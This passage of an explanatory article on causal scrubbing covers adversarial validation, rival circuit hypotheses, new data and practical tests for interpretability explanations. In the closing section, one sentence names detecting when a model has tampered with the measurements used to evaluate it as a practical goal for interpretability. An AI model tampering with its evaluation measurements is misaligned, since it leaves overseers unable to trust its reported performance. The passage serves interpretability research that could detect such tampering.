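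A join only removes swaps, and the program still chooses at random among the rest. A search for the worst swap can instead use the same replacement for a whole group of inputs. A commenter pointed out that this can be more aggressive than any random choice within groups and doesn't correspond to a join.

This difference decides the result in the sum example. Whenever the joined hypothesis permits replacing a +1 with a −1, the reverse swap is equally likely, so the gains and losses cancel. The loss therefore stays at 2 whatever the opponent adds, even the true hypothesis that the last number matters. Scheurer and colleagues expected a worst-case test to avoid both examples, which is right if the test uses the single worst swap but not if it joins hypotheses. With squared loss, adding the true hypothesis would lower the loss from 6 to 4, and the opponent would succeed.

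Adversarial validation also has an unsolved problem. Researchers can join two hypotheses only if their model graphs have the same shape. They can add steps that leave the computation unchanged to make the graphs match, but the same model can be drawn as many different graphs, and the opponent may need one that doesn't fit the original. For example, one hypothesis might treat a layer as separate neurons, while the other splits the same activations into directions that each mix many neurons. Redwood considered this a serious problem because such rewrites seem very important in practice. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Redwood credits with much of the idea, had worked on the problem for a while without solving it.

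An opponent also cannot overturn the hypothesis that everything in the model matters, because that hypothesis already permits no real swaps. The scheme therefore has to reward specific explanations as well. Redwood tentatively suggested limiting how much a hypothesis may reduce the randomness of scrubbing.

A researcher can ask a colleague to add plausible details to the hypothesis by hand. This takes a few more runs, but it catches only the omissions that the colleague thinks of.

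### Rival hypotheses

A score of 100% is weak evidence for a hypothesis if hypotheses that the researcher knows to be wrong get the same score. In the XOR example, three hypotheses all scored 100%, so the score gives no reason to prefer any of them.

She can also put deliberate mistakes into her hypothesis to see which ones the test detects. In the sum example, a hypothesis that leaves out one of the digits from 0 to 9 raises the loss from 2 to about 3.7. The test can therefore detect a missing digit, but not a missing −1 or +1.

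There may be a great many rival explanations. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports many circuits that compute XOR perfectly in small networks trained on it, each with several valid interpretations. Hadad and colleagues give a simpler example, a network that combines the outputs of six components by XOR and always returns its second input, x2. One component computes x2 directly. Another computes x1 and a third computes the XOR of x1 and x2, and combining those two outputs also gives x2. Either circuit matches the network on every input, so comparing outputs can't show which is the better explanation.

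Each rival hypothesis takes some thought and another run, and researchers can test only the ones they think of. The ranking can also be misleading. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits of equal size that the same program found from different starting points. Sometimes a circuit with a higher faithfulness score performed worse on new prompts than another of these circuits.

Small differences in score between rival hypotheses may depend on how the researcher set up the test. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) argues that evidence from circuits doesn't hold up under reasonable changes to the analysis. In causal scrubbing, for example, a researcher can draw unimportant activations all from the same input or from separate ones. Before she prefers a hypothesis that scores a few points higher, she should check that it also scores higher under the other choice.

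### Other data

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that explanations that fit the observed data equally well can make arbitrarily different claims about unseen data. The best new inputs for distinguishing such explanations are those on which they predict different answers.

Changing how often each input appears is sometimes enough to catch a false acceptance, as when the second bit is 1 in only 30% of the XOR inputs. But in the sum example, changing the share of lists that end in +1 never helps, because swaps in the two directions are still equally common. The researcher should therefore compare outputs on the new data too.

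She may also need to repeat the search for an explanation. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that adding, removing or substituting a few equivalent examples can change which circuit a program finds, and introduces a method that guarantees stability against changes to the dataset.

New data take time to collect, and the model may perform much better or worse on them, so the researcher has to measure the original loss and the baselines again. The test still can't reveal a mechanism that none of the new inputs activates.

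### What people can do with an explanation

Shlegeris, who helped develop causal scrubbing, wanted to judge explanations by what people can do with them. In his review under Redwood Research's post, he went further and recommended that researchers who use a model's internals measure success on practical tasks instead of using faithfulness metrics. His examples included weak-to-strong generalisation, which means getting good performance from a strong model with only a weaker supervisor, and detecting when a model has tampered with the measurements that people use to evaluate it.

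Even a simple search for an adversarial example (an input that makes the model fail) would expose the false hypothesis about the sum. Suppose a researcher sees the model answer 22 for [4, 9, 6, 1], where the correct sum is 20. She believes the model ignores the last number, so she changes it to −1, which lowers the correct sum to 18. She expects the model to still answer 22, an error of 4. Instead it answers 20, and the error is still 2.

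This kind of test takes more work than calculating a score, and it may fail because the researcher lacks skill rather than because the explanation is wrong. A success may depend on only one part of the explanation, so the rest could still be wrong.

For weak models, adversarial examples need a baseline as well. A classifier that is 60% accurate already fails on 40% of random inputs. The explanation has helped only if the researcher finds failures more often than that, or correctly predicts which wrong answer the model will give.
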